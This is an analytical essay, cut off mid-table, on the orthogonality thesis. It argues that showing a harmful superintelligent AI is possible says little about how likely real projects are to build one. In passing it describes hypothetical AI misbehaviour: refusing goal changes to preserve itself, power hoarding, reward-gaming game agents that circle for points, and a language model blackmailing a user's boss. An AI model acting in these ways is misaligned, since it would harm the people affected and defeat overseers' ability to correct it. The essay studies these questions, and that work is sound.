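# What results about possible AI agents show about the goals of the AIs that real projects build

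## Two ways to read a claim about AI goals

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety is largely about what advanced AI systems will try to do and whether people could live with the results. Many of its arguments include a claim like "A superintelligent AI could want only paperclips," which can be read in two ways. The design-space reading is that at least one possible AI system is far cleverer than any human and cares only about paperclips. The probability reading is that the companies and laboratories building AI are likely to produce such a system. The probability reading is an alarming forecast, but a person can accept the design-space reading without worrying.

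The two readings are easy to confuse because English uses "could" for both. An engineer who says a bridge could collapse is warning of a real risk, while a philosopher who says the sun could fail to rise tomorrow usually means only that this is logically possible.

An agent is a system that pursues goals. In *General purpose intelligence*, the Oxford researcher Armstrong uses the rough test that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Money is an instrumental goal for most people because they want it for what it buys. This literature uses a deliberately narrow definition of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*,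 the philosopher Bostrom (2012) defines it roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so an agent can be extremely intelligent and still have wicked or silly goals.

The design space is the set of all agents that could exist, whether or not anyone would or could build them. Real projects produce only some of these agents. Developers of modern AI mostly train a system rather than write goals into it by hand. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well on examples and feedback, and whatever goals the system has result from this training. The development process includes training and everything else that determines which agent a project produces and releases, such as the data, the tests and the developers' own choices. An agent is misaligned if it has goals that its developers did not intend and would not want.

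### The space of possible minds

The idea of surveying all possible minds predates the worry about AIs that maximize paperclips. Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. Yampolskiy (2014) returned to the idea in *The Universe of Minds*. He equated minds with software, which let him prove simple things about the set of all possible minds, such as that it is infinite.

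In between, writers had begun using the picture to argue against a particular mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the Singularity Institute for AI in 2000, complained in 2008 that people guess at an alien mind's motives from their own. Bostrom quotes his example of old pulp science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would find her attractive. The artist had treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without considering the monster's mind.

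The mistake is natural because we can predict a good deal about other humans. LessWrong's *Mind design space*, an entry on a web forum devoted to reasoning and AI, points out that a human stranger will very probably feel happiness and anger, see and hear, and speak a language. Those regularities come from a shared evolutionary past, which a machine need not have. Bostrom compares Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the television comedian. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but they are close together in the space of all logical possibilities, and an artificial mind could be very far from both. Bostrom's examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, another that calculates decimal places of pi for ever, and one that maximises paperclips.

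Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article that Yudkowsky has defended against critics, illustrates how large the space of possible minds is. Descriptions a million bits long can pick out up to 2^1,000,000 different minds. If even one of these has a certain property, it is true that such a mind is possible and false that no mind could be like that. The huge number of candidates makes it easier for an example to exist, but it doesn't measure how likely a given laboratory is to build one. As Arbital acknowledges, the argument applies to any property, so it would equally support the existence of minds that think two and two make five.

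### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's narrower one

Bostrom turned this picture into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with these axes, nearly every point stands for an agent that is at least logically possible. Bostrom allows for some gaps, since a very dim system may lack the memory for very complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

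Part of the support comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact and still have no desire to do what humans think those facts give it reason to do. Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume's view, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might be immensely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires, and designers could still give it any goal they liked.

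Bostrom also does not have to deny that some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday, so he will always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man can still plan superbly, which makes him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Restricting intelligence to planning skill is sensible if the question is what a powerful machine would do, since a machine that plans well is powerful whether or not its goals are rational.

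Armstrong wrote that the thesis is false if taken literally and had to be narrowed before it could be defended, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient in the first place. He excluded such goals, as well as goals so complicated that the agent could not function well with them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to consult. He also dropped the suggestion that an agent's goals and intelligence can change freely. With those two kinds of goals excluded, he claimed only that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

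For agents that humans could build, Armstrong tried to establish an even weaker claim, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. This can mean that high intelligence rules out very few goals, which is a claim about which agents are possible. It can also mean that knowing an agent is highly intelligent tells us almost nothing about what it probably wants, which is a claim about how common different goals are in some population of agents. Armstrong's arguments bear on the first claim, since he describes ways to build an agent with a given goal but doesn't estimate how often anyone would do so.

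### The two logical forms

Written out, the design-space reading of a claim about AI goals has this form:

*There is an agent x such that x is highly intelligent and x has goal G.*

The orthogonality thesis asserts this for more or less every G. No builder appears in it, and no method or date. The probability reading has a different form:

*The process D yields an agent with goal G with probability p.*

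In symbols, the first is ∃x (x is highly intelligent and x has G), and the second is P(G | D) = p. Someone who asserts the second needs to describe D and give at least a rough value for p, neither of which is needed to assert the first.

The probability claim implies the existence claim, but not the reverse. If a process has any probability above zero of producing highly intelligent agents with goal G, then such agents are possible. But the existence of such an agent somewhere in the design space is compatible with every value of p, including zero, because the process may never go near it. The AI researcher Goertzel (2015) gives an example in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name. Classical thermodynamics permits, in principle, a person's head to turn suddenly into a working three-headed robot chicken that adores the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody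 plans for this.

To take invented numbers, suppose a highly intelligent agent could have any of 1,000 final goals, and 990 of them would be harmful to humans. One project picks a goal at random, with equal chances for each, so its probability of building a harmful agent is 99%. A second project trains and tests its agent in a way that produces one of the other ten goals 95% of the time, so its probability is 5%. Both projects draw on the same 1,000 possible goals, and the claim "a highly intelligent agent with a harmful goal could exist" is true for both. The claim therefore doesn't help someone tell which of the two projects they are dealing with.

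A claim about how likely an AI is to have a certain goal has to specify the goal as well as the process that produces the AI. Suppose paperclips are one of the 990 harmful goals. The lottery produces the paperclip agent once in 1,000 tries. If the second project's failures fall evenly over the harmful goals, it produces that agent about once in 20,000 tries (5% divided by 990). For someone who mentions paperclips only as a stand-in for harmful goals in general, the relevant figure is the chance of getting any harmful goal, so a critic who shows that paperclips in particular are improbable has not answered that person.

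By the same arithmetic, a project can be dangerous even when nearly all possible goals are harmless. If 990 of the goals are harmless and ten are harmful, but a flaw in the training steers the project to one of the ten 95% of the time, the project is nearly certain to do harm.

### The charge that speakers slide between readings

Critics have for years accused writers on AI risk of missing this distinction. Goertzel reduced the argument for alarm to three steps. The first is that there is a wide variety of possible minds, many of them powerful and indifferent to humans. The second is that it is "[possible/highly probable]" that the powerful AIs humans create will be indifferent in this way. The third is that such AIs would probably do bad things to us. The alternatives in the second step are Goertzel's. He grants that the outcome is possible, but he objected to how often people around the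 Singularity Institute insisted that it was highly probable. As he remembers it, they argued that a "random mind" from the space of minds would almost surely not care about human beings. He replied that a mind that people engineer and teach is not random.

Goertzel's evidence about those conversations is his own recollection. He is more careful about Bostrom's book, and concedes that it never explicitly calls catastrophe probable. He objects to its tone. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Goertzel thinks it shows only that doom is not ruled out. That is a fair criticism of the title, though an objection to tone is much weaker than an objection to an inference.

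About ten years after Bostrom's paper, a critic from the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good and pays a lot of attention to AI risk, distinguished three versions of the thesis. The modest version is that almost any motive can in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not *necessarily* be benign. A middle version is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The boldest is that intelligence and motives have almost no relationship, and that friendly AI is therefore extremely unlikely, since friendly motives are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. According to the critic, people defend the modest version when challenged and return to a bolder one afterwards.

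The name of the thesis may contribute to this misreading, because many people who know some statistics take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". But quantities plotted on perpendicular axes can still be correlated. On a chart of people's heights and weights, almost any height can go with a wide range of weights, yet taller people are heavier on average.

The boldest version contains a second mistake. Suppose that in the toy case, the second project produces agents with one of the ten harmless goals 95% of the time at every level of intelligence. Goals and intelligence are then uncorrelated, but the probability of harm is still 5%. To conclude from this lack of correlation that an AI is almost certainly harmful, one must also assume that the process draws evenly from the possible goals, which is a very strong assumption.

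The critic ran two small polls to find out how many people hold the boldest version of the thesis. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Somebody then pointed out that "no relationship" might mean "no strict logical implication", so those 14 may have been endorsing the modest version. In the second poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that describe theoretical possibility. However, an early comment on that poll had declared the statistical option clearly false, which presumably put others off choosing it. The critic admitted both problems, and still guessed that between 20% and 80% of the effective altruists who know the thesis understand it as independence. The polls are poor evidence of how common each reading is and better evidence of how ambiguous the wording is,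 since even someone trying to separate the readings wrote a question that conflated them.

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, made a related but sharper complaint. He wrote that people interpret the thesis in a "true-but-useless" way when they defend it and in a "useful-but-implausible" way when they draw conclusions from it, and that they may not notice the switch. As a test, he asked whether there exist arbitrarily powerful agents that want to maximise paperclips, that want to maximise phlogiston (a nonexistent substance that early chemists believed in), or that have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Proponents he had spoken to said no to the last because, in their view, circular preferences do not count as goals.

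Geraschenko argued that once the thesis allows one exclusion, others may follow as we learn more about intelligence. The thesis is probably false if it covers every goal that our present understanding does not rule out, and a tautology if it covers only the goals that powerful agents can have. He added that there are infinitely many integers, but none has two different prime factorisations.

This objection goes further than the charge about possibility and probability, because it casts doubt on the existence claim itself. Yudkowsky replied that the size of the design space was only the first and crudest argument, useful for breaking the habit of asking what "AIs" want, and that it would prove too much if treated as the whole case. He relied more on later arguments, such as the one that an agent which understands what it wants has a reason to refuse changes to its goals, as Gandhi would refuse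 a pill that made him want to kill. He also saw no harm in giving up circular preferences, because a paperclip maximiser and a friendly AI should both still be possible without them.

### What the thesis was aimed at

Defenders of the thesis mainly reply that critics fault it for failing at something it was never meant to do. Arbital presents it, in a weak and a strong form, as an assertion about the logical design space that implies nothing about whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a kind machine. The thesis is meant to refute the inevitability claim, which is that every sufficiently intelligent agent will end up with a certain goal whatever its design. Arbital gives two examples of such claims. One is that any AI will pursue only its own survival as a final end. The other is that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect, find the goal stupid and embrace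 the good of all sapient life. An inevitability claim has the form "for every x, if x is highly intelligent, then x has G", so one possible highly intelligent agent without G would refute it.

Armstrong names people who held something like the view he argues against. A. Kornai started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. M. Waser argued that any AI will tend towards certain moralities, given mild constraints at the start. Armstrong suspected that such views owe much of their appeal to their vocabulary. "All rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, but it no longer does when reworded as "All superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task." He also quotes an online commentator who wondered how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

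The founding texts mostly support the defenders, since neither Bostrom nor Armstrong treats real AIs as random draws from the possible ones. Bostrom states in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility. It does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. He treats predicting an agent's goals as a separate task, and the first method he lists is to ask who will build the agent, what goals they will want it to have, and whether they are able to give it those goals. Armstrong writes that a specific team will build the first AIs by specific methods, which will probably focus on a narrow range of the possible goals. For designers, he concludes, the relevance of the thesis is therefore "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

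Bostrom does make one claim about what is easier to build, which bears on what real projects might produce. Just before he states the orthogonality thesis, he writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand grains, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This may be right, but the thesis doesn't support it, and Bostrom doesn't argue for it at that point. A reader who sees the two together could easily think that the thesis proves the claim.

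The charge of equivocation applies much better to some of the people who use the orthogonality thesis than to the thesis itself. Arbital says the thesis matters because it is a premise for two propositions: that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that it is possible to fail in the attempt, in which case the AI will not decide on its own to be nice. Neither proposition includes a probability. Geraschenko readily gave up strong inevitability but replied that it is not the only alternative to orthogonality, and he seems right about this. Nearly every sensible view about real AI projects falls between "every intelligent agent will be kind" and "any goal is as likely as any other." Reading Bostrom and Armstrong should make someone who is convinced that intelligence brings kindness a good deal more worried, but it gives people who never believed that little reason to change their estimate.

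## Kinds of possibility, from logical consistency to what engineers can build

The "could" in the design-space reading can be weak or strong. "A superintelligent AI could want only paperclips" may mean only that the description of such an AI contains no contradiction. It may also mean that a company could build one with existing methods. Both are claims about what can exist, but the second needs much more evidence.

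In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished logical, physical, biological and historical possibility to ask which living things Darwin's theory allows. As Philosophy News summarises his chapter, a creature can be biologically impossible because it would break a law of biology, if there are any, or merely because history has left no way for it to evolve. A winged horse is logically possible, but there may be no series of small, viable changes that leads from today's horses to one.

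A similar scale for AI agents has five grades:

1. *Logical possibility*: the description of the agent is consistent. A precise definition without contradictions is enough to show this.
2. *Physical possibility*: the agent fits into a universe with limited matter, energy and time. To show this, one has to show that its memory and computation stay within those limits.
3. *Feasibility*: the agent can run on an amount of computing power that somebody could assemble. The evidence is an algorithm together with an estimate of what it costs to run.
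4. *Competitiveness*: with equal resources, the agent does about as well as agents with other goals. This takes a comparison with rivals, or a proof that the goal imposes no handicap.
5. *Reachability*: humans have, or could develop, a method that produces the agent. The evidence is the method itself and trials of what comes out of it.

A feasible agent is also physically possible, and a physically possible agent is also logically possible. Competitiveness and reachability are different, because neither implies the other. Engineers might build a paperclip maximiser that is slower than its rivals, and a highly competitive one might be possible that no training method ever produces. Reachability comes last because it is closest to the probability reading, but a reachable agent is not necessarily likely to be built, since people may have a method and never use it.

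### The ultraweak, weak and strong versions

Arbital has three versions of the orthogonality thesis, which belong at different places on this scale. The ultraweak version, which it doesn't formally define, is roughly that some possible mind wants paperclips. That mind may be feeble, limited in how intelligent it can become, or much harder to specify than other minds. According to the weak version, making paperclips is a manageable task, so there is a possible agent that does it well. The strong version adds that this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that creating it involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing its goal.

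Arbital explains the strong version by imagining aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still grow food in the meantime. The strong version implies that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally clever agent that does it for the money. This would be false if the first agent needed a blind spot to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, because the paid agent wouldn't need one and would outperform it.

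The ultraweak version claims little more than logical possibility. The weak version requires a capable agent but puts no limit on the resources it uses, so one can read it as a claim about logical possibility, physical possibility or feasibility. The strong version is about competitiveness. None of the three includes a method that humans could follow, and none applies to every type of agent. Arbital's example of an exception is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework it to care about filling the world with diamonds.

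### Testing the arguments with 2 + 2 = 5

Arbital lists its arguments roughly in order of strength and usefully checks whether the same reasoning could also show that there are minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind may well exist, but it would presumably go wrong whenever it had to count. If an argument supports the existence of this mind and the paperclip maximiser equally well, it can't show that the paperclip maximiser is competent.

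The argument from the size of the design space fails because the same argument would work for any property. Arbital accepts that, for someone who finds a desire for paperclips as strange as bad arithmetic, the argument supports at most the ultraweak version.

Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be leads to a bad argument and a better one. The bad argument is that some process inside a mind makes it rank curing cancer above making paperclips, and a different mind could contain a different process. That is true, but it is equally true of the process that makes a mind answer "4" to "What is 2 + 2?", so the argument doesn't show any difference between goals and arithmetic.

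The better argument is that planning consists of factual questions. "How many paperclips will there be if I build this factory?" has a true answer, and an agent can work it out without any opinion on whether paperclips are worth having. An agent could therefore know everything we know about physics and factories and choose whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Goals can be separated from the rest of knowledge in a way that arithmetic can't, since an agent that gets its sums wrong will also get the factory wrong. This argument supports much more than logical possibility, because it gives a reason to think that a silly goal doesn't limit what an agent can understand.

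Hume's distinction alone does not quite establish competitiveness. An agent with limited time has to decide what to investigate, and Arbital concedes in an unfinished passage that the distinction does not cover this choice. A paperclip maximiser with no curiosity might neglect electromagnetism and fall behind. Arbital answers that if we can see how electromagnetism would help with making paperclips, a highly intelligent maximiser can see it too, and will study the subject for that reason.

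The argument from stability, illustrated by Gandhi's pill, is that an agent that understands its goal has a reason to refuse changes to it. False beliefs are easier to correct. Someone who thinks the sky is green has a similar reason to refuse to start thinking it blue, since they expect that future self to be mistaken. But a sensible believer allows for error, so they look up and change their mind if they see blue. Wanting paperclips involves no such check, because an agent that wants them would not expect to get more by making its goal depend on an observation.

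This argument passes the test, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Geraschenko objected that an agent that tries to preserve its preferences may be unable to become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. The argument also starts from an agent that already has the goal, so it doesn't show whether any method would produce such an agent.

Explicit formulas are stronger evidence that an agent can have any goal, because researchers have written down definitions of agents that pursue whatever goal one inserts. Nobody has an equally simple design for an otherwise effective agent that lets the user choose what 2 + 2 equals. Any claim that agents inevitably have particular goals is false of the agents these formulas define. However, these agents are larger than the environments they act in, so the formulas show that such agents are logically possible, not that they are physically possible.

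The simplest formulas also leave out agents that can modify themselves. By early 2017, research on "tiling agents", which reason about the successors they might build, had produced definitions of agents that reflect on themselves and keep their preferences. These agents need computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they consider. For scale, the doubly exponential function 2^(2^n) reaches about 10^308 at n = 10, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

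Arbital argues that anyone who still thinks all AIs will end up kind has to claim that researchers can make kind agents practical to build, but never paperclip maximisers. That would be an odd belief to hold without a reason. Still, this challenge only shifts the burden of proof, and demonstrating feasibility would require an agent that runs.

### Christiano's objection to 99%

Readers of the Arbital page could vote on how confident they were in the thesis, and some, apparently including Yudkowsky, chose 99%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in the comments what "arbitrarily powerful" was meant to include. Even a very crude search program becomes powerful with unlimited computing power. If the thesis requires agents that are also efficient, he wrote, "99% seems clearly crazy". He thought the thesis had to require efficiency if "can exist" meant physical possibility, because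 every physical system has limited resources.

Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as the agents become more sophisticated. If the maximiser needed to be only 50% as efficient, he would call the thesis at least "very likely", but he still thought 99% confidence was far too high. He found only the argument about unbounded agents robust, but it has no bearing on efficiency, and he wouldn't have put 99% confidence even in that.

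He sketched several ways in which goals might affect efficiency:

- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes and have to work constantly to stop some of them from spreading at the expense of its goal. An agent that simply wanted to expand its own influence could let its character drift and save itself the work.
- Some of the most useful algorithms may by nature optimise sensory signals, and redirecting them towards something in the outside world may always use up part of the agent's resources.
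- A goal may have to shape even an agent's small-scale behaviour, in which case complicated goals would cost a little more to pursue than simple ones.

Christiano put less weight on these examples than on the general point that nobody understands the matter well enough to be so sure.

Christiano thought that if efficiency does rule out some goals, it is much more likely to rule out human values than the goal of making paperclips, so most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news. Critics of the thesis usually hope it is false because they expect that AIs would then turn out kind. He didn't think a small handicap would matter much, though. In his toy model, two projects compete to take over the world, and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still comes out ahead about 48% of the time. He worried more about people who casually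 estimate that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%.

Competition could also change the goals of agents that already exist. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a human's, that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Alice foresees that it will have no reason to reward her once she has done so, and she treats it badly. The AGI would achieve its original goal better if it could visibly rewrite itself to hate breaking promises. This works only if it cares how others treat it and if they can at least partly observe its goals.

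Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" in their own way. Their weak thesis is that, for almost any combination of intelligence and goal, the two are compatible in *some* environment, and their strong thesis is that they are compatible in *every* environment. They reject the strong thesis. They argue that an AGI with no serious rivals could keep its goal, but that agents among thousands of equals, all close to the edge of survival, might converge on nearly the same goals. They support this with game theory and a piece of fiction, which show how convergence could happen but not how strong the pressure would be.

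### Three claims about human methods

Editorial notes near the end of Arbital's article contain three refinements that, according to the notes, carry most of the practical implications:

- *Implementation dependence*: the methods of AI development open to humans are varied enough to yield both AIs that share our values and AIs that do not.
- *Value loadability*: at least one feasible method lets developers choose freely which goal an advanced agent gets.
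- *Pragmatic inevitability*: there is some goal G such that almost all feasible methods produce an agent that behaves as if it pursues G, perhaps among other things.

Implementation dependence, value loadability and pragmatic inevitability are claims about reachability, because they concern the methods humans could use, and we can't learn about those methods from the size of the design space. To show implementation dependence, we need at least two methods that produce different results, or one method that can produce either result. Showing value loadability would require using a single method to instil a range of different goals. Showing pragmatic inevitability would require surveying nearly everything developers could do.

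The notes call implementation dependence the core of the policy argument that solving the alignment problem is both necessary and possible, which seems right. A kind superintelligence that is possible in principle would be no use to anybody if humans had no way to build it. The orthogonality thesis therefore gives less support than it first appears to for the two propositions that Arbital draws from it, that people could build a nice AI and that they could try and fail. Christiano, for example, gave significant probability to the idea that only some manageable goals can be stable in powerful AIs with limited resources, possibly because developers can adequately supervise only goals defined on sensory data. Goals friendly to humans might not be among the stable ones.

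The notes also treat implementation dependence as an answer to pragmatic inevitability, but both can be true. Suppose humans could use 100 methods to build AI, of which 98 produce agents that hoard power and two produce agents that share our values. Implementation dependence is true because humans could build either kind of AI, and pragmatic inevitability is true because almost all the methods lead to hoarding. Even then, the chance of a hoarding AI would depend on which methods developers used.

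### Would a superintelligence outgrow a silly goal?

Some philosophers doubt that an AI could be superintelligent and keep a goal like making paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say the usual argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, which is human intelligence but more of it, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

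Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the AI would be dangerous. A chess program plays superbly but has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about that world and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think this couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning.

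Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can have that thought but needn't accept it. A machine that wants only to win at Go might consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". If negative utility means fewer wins, the sentence is false, other things being equal, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe it. If negative utility means more suffering, the machine may well agree but act no differently, because it wants only to win at Go.

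Häggström argues that reflection wouldn't change the goal either, because a paperclip maximiser would judge any alternative goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer it 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

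Häggström admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. The reasoning would fail if three contested views were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it.

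In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that the usual philosophical form of the third view would not help anyway. In the strong form he considers, moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers on right and wrong without caring about either, but they say that the professor's judgements are not sincere moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung says "is not comforting".

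This seems a convincing answer to anyone who relies on internalism as a view about what moral judgements *are*. It doesn't refute the belief that, as a fact about minds, a full understanding of morality always changes what an agent does. That belief contradicts the orthogonality thesis even when the thesis claims only logical possibility, and it would need evidence about all possible minds.

Müller and Cannon don't supply evidence of that kind. That humans revise their goals shows that some generally intelligent agents do so, but the orthogonality thesis requires only one that doesn't. Their argument is more plausible as a claim about what generally intelligent agents *tend* to do, which matters for the probability reading. Häggström takes up a suggestion of Armstrong's about what might follow from such a tendency. An agent's final goal might move around the space of possible goals as the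 agent reflects. The orthogonality thesis implies that the goal could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order implies that there is only one place it could settle. There could also be a moderate number of such places, and developers would then need to find out which are good and start the agent close enough to one of those.

### Whether intelligence needs values of its own

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) raises an objection based on biology. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its disgust is both a reaction to something unpleasant and an implicit prediction that the berry would make it ill. Vision similarly picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. He concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

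The argument so far covers only minds that evolved, while the orthogonality thesis covers every possible mind. Heylighen extends the argument with the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine every chain of events that might be relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2,000. Organisms cope by using their many values to filter out what they can ignore. Heylighen argues that an agent that judged everything by one fixed goal would lack these filters, and that no physical computer could carry out the search it would need.

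If Heylighen is right, a paperclip maximiser is logically possible but not feasible. Chess is an awkward example for him, though, because AlphaZero, which Müller and Cannon mention, already plays such games at a superhuman level. It is trained only to win, and it doesn't need to examine 10^88 sequences because it has learned which positions look promising. A paperclip maximiser would also need filters, but they could be learned estimates of what leads to paperclips. The frame problem rules out an agent that finds the perfect plan by checking everything, but an agent could pursue one goal very well without doing that. Heylighen replies in part that such shortcuts are specific to their problems and don't obviously carry over to an open-ended world. He may be right, but that is an open empirical question, and he has not shown that filters for the wider world must bring human-like values.

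His claim about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, is about reachability. They learn to continue human writing, so he thinks they absorb what people value along with what people know. He puts the probability that a model asked for a design that maximises paperclip production will suggest using human flesh at zero. Zero is too strong even on his own account, since he also imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss, and he relies on further safeguards to prevent this. Even if he were right about language models, agents built in other ways could still have the goals he thinks language models lack.

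Dung, by contrast, suggests that goals and skill already vary independently in systems built with reinforcement learning. In this method, developers write a rule that gives out reward, and the system learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. The method works for almost any rule, with some exceptions, such as rules that give reward too rarely. Game-playing systems, for instance, have become very good at collecting points in ways that make no sense as play, such as going round in circles indefinitely. Dung's conclusion depends on the reward rule fixing the system's final goal, which he tentatively assumes. He leaves open whether training on just any rule could also produce the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence.

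## What an existence result establishes

An existence result shows that at least one possible agent has a certain property. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it implies many such results, including that a highly intelligent agent could want only paperclips. An existence result can refute the claim that no agent could have a certain property, but on its own it gives almost no information about how common that property is.

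### What a single exception refutes

A universal claim about all possible agents, such as "No intelligent agent would want only paperclips", is false if there is one possible exception.

If an optimist claims that none of a million possible highly intelligent agents is harmful, a critic can refute the claim by pointing to one that is. This shows only that at least one agent is harmful, and the total could be anything from one to a million. The optimist can still claim that nearly all the agents are harmless, or that all the ones anybody will build are, and the critic's example refutes neither claim. Falling back in this way is honest as long as the optimist admits to having changed the claim and defends the new one.

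A worse response is to redefine "intelligent" so that the exception no longer counts. Arbital mentions philosophers who include the reasonableness of an agent's ends in the definition of intelligence. Such a definition preserves the optimist's universal claim but makes it useless for predicting what powerful machines will do.

The orthogonality thesis is partly a claim about all goals, so a single goal that no agent could pursue capably would refute a version without exceptions. One of Arbital's examples is the contradictory goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Another is to make a certain cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the universe, come out as zero as often as possible, which nobody could work out how to do even for a huge reward. Arbital therefore claims only that capable agents are possible for goals that one can make progress on. These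 exceptions don't support the view that intelligence always brings kindness, because every harmful goal would have to be an exception too.

### Well-meaning AIs are also possible

Some possible AI agents are kind and others are harmful. The possibility of even one kind agent refutes the pessimist's claim that every possible AI would care only about its own survival, but it doesn't show that a project will build a kind one. Arguing that the worry is overblown because a superintelligence could be kind makes the same mistake as arguing that we are doomed because one could be murderous.

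In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, the philosopher Betz (2016) describes a version of the optimist's mistake from debates about energy policy. The conservation group WWF published a scenario in which the world runs entirely on renewable energy by 2050, and concluded that people can achieve this. Betz replies that the scenario shows only that the outcome is consistent with what we know, and feasible if many favourable assumptions hold. It doesn't show that anyone can make those assumptions come true. As an example of a possibility that nobody can bring about, he notes that the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even.

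Betz also warns against basing a decision on one convenient scenario. In 2015, auditors estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros. The responsible minister announced that the energy companies' reserves of 38.3 billion were enough, although they covered only costs near the bottom of that range. The possible goals of an AI are extremely varied, and if possible outcomes are varied enough, one can justify any decision by choosing an outcome that supports it.

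### How far a probability should move

An existence result can still change a probability, by removing a reason for thinking that the outcome could not happen. Let N be the claim that high intelligence rules out harmful goals. Someone who is unsure about N can work out the chance that a project's highly intelligent AI turns out harmful like this:

P(harm) = P(N) × 0 + (1 − P(N)) × h

Here h is the chance of harm if N is false. The first term is zero because there would be no harm if N were true. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

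Suppose someone gives N a probability of 0.3 and sets h at 0.1. Their total is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If they then learn of a possible agent that is highly intelligent and has harmful goals, P(N) falls to zero and the total rises to 0.10. How much difference this makes depends on how strongly they believed N before:

| Probability of N before | Chance of harm before | Chance of harm after | Multiplied by |
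|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
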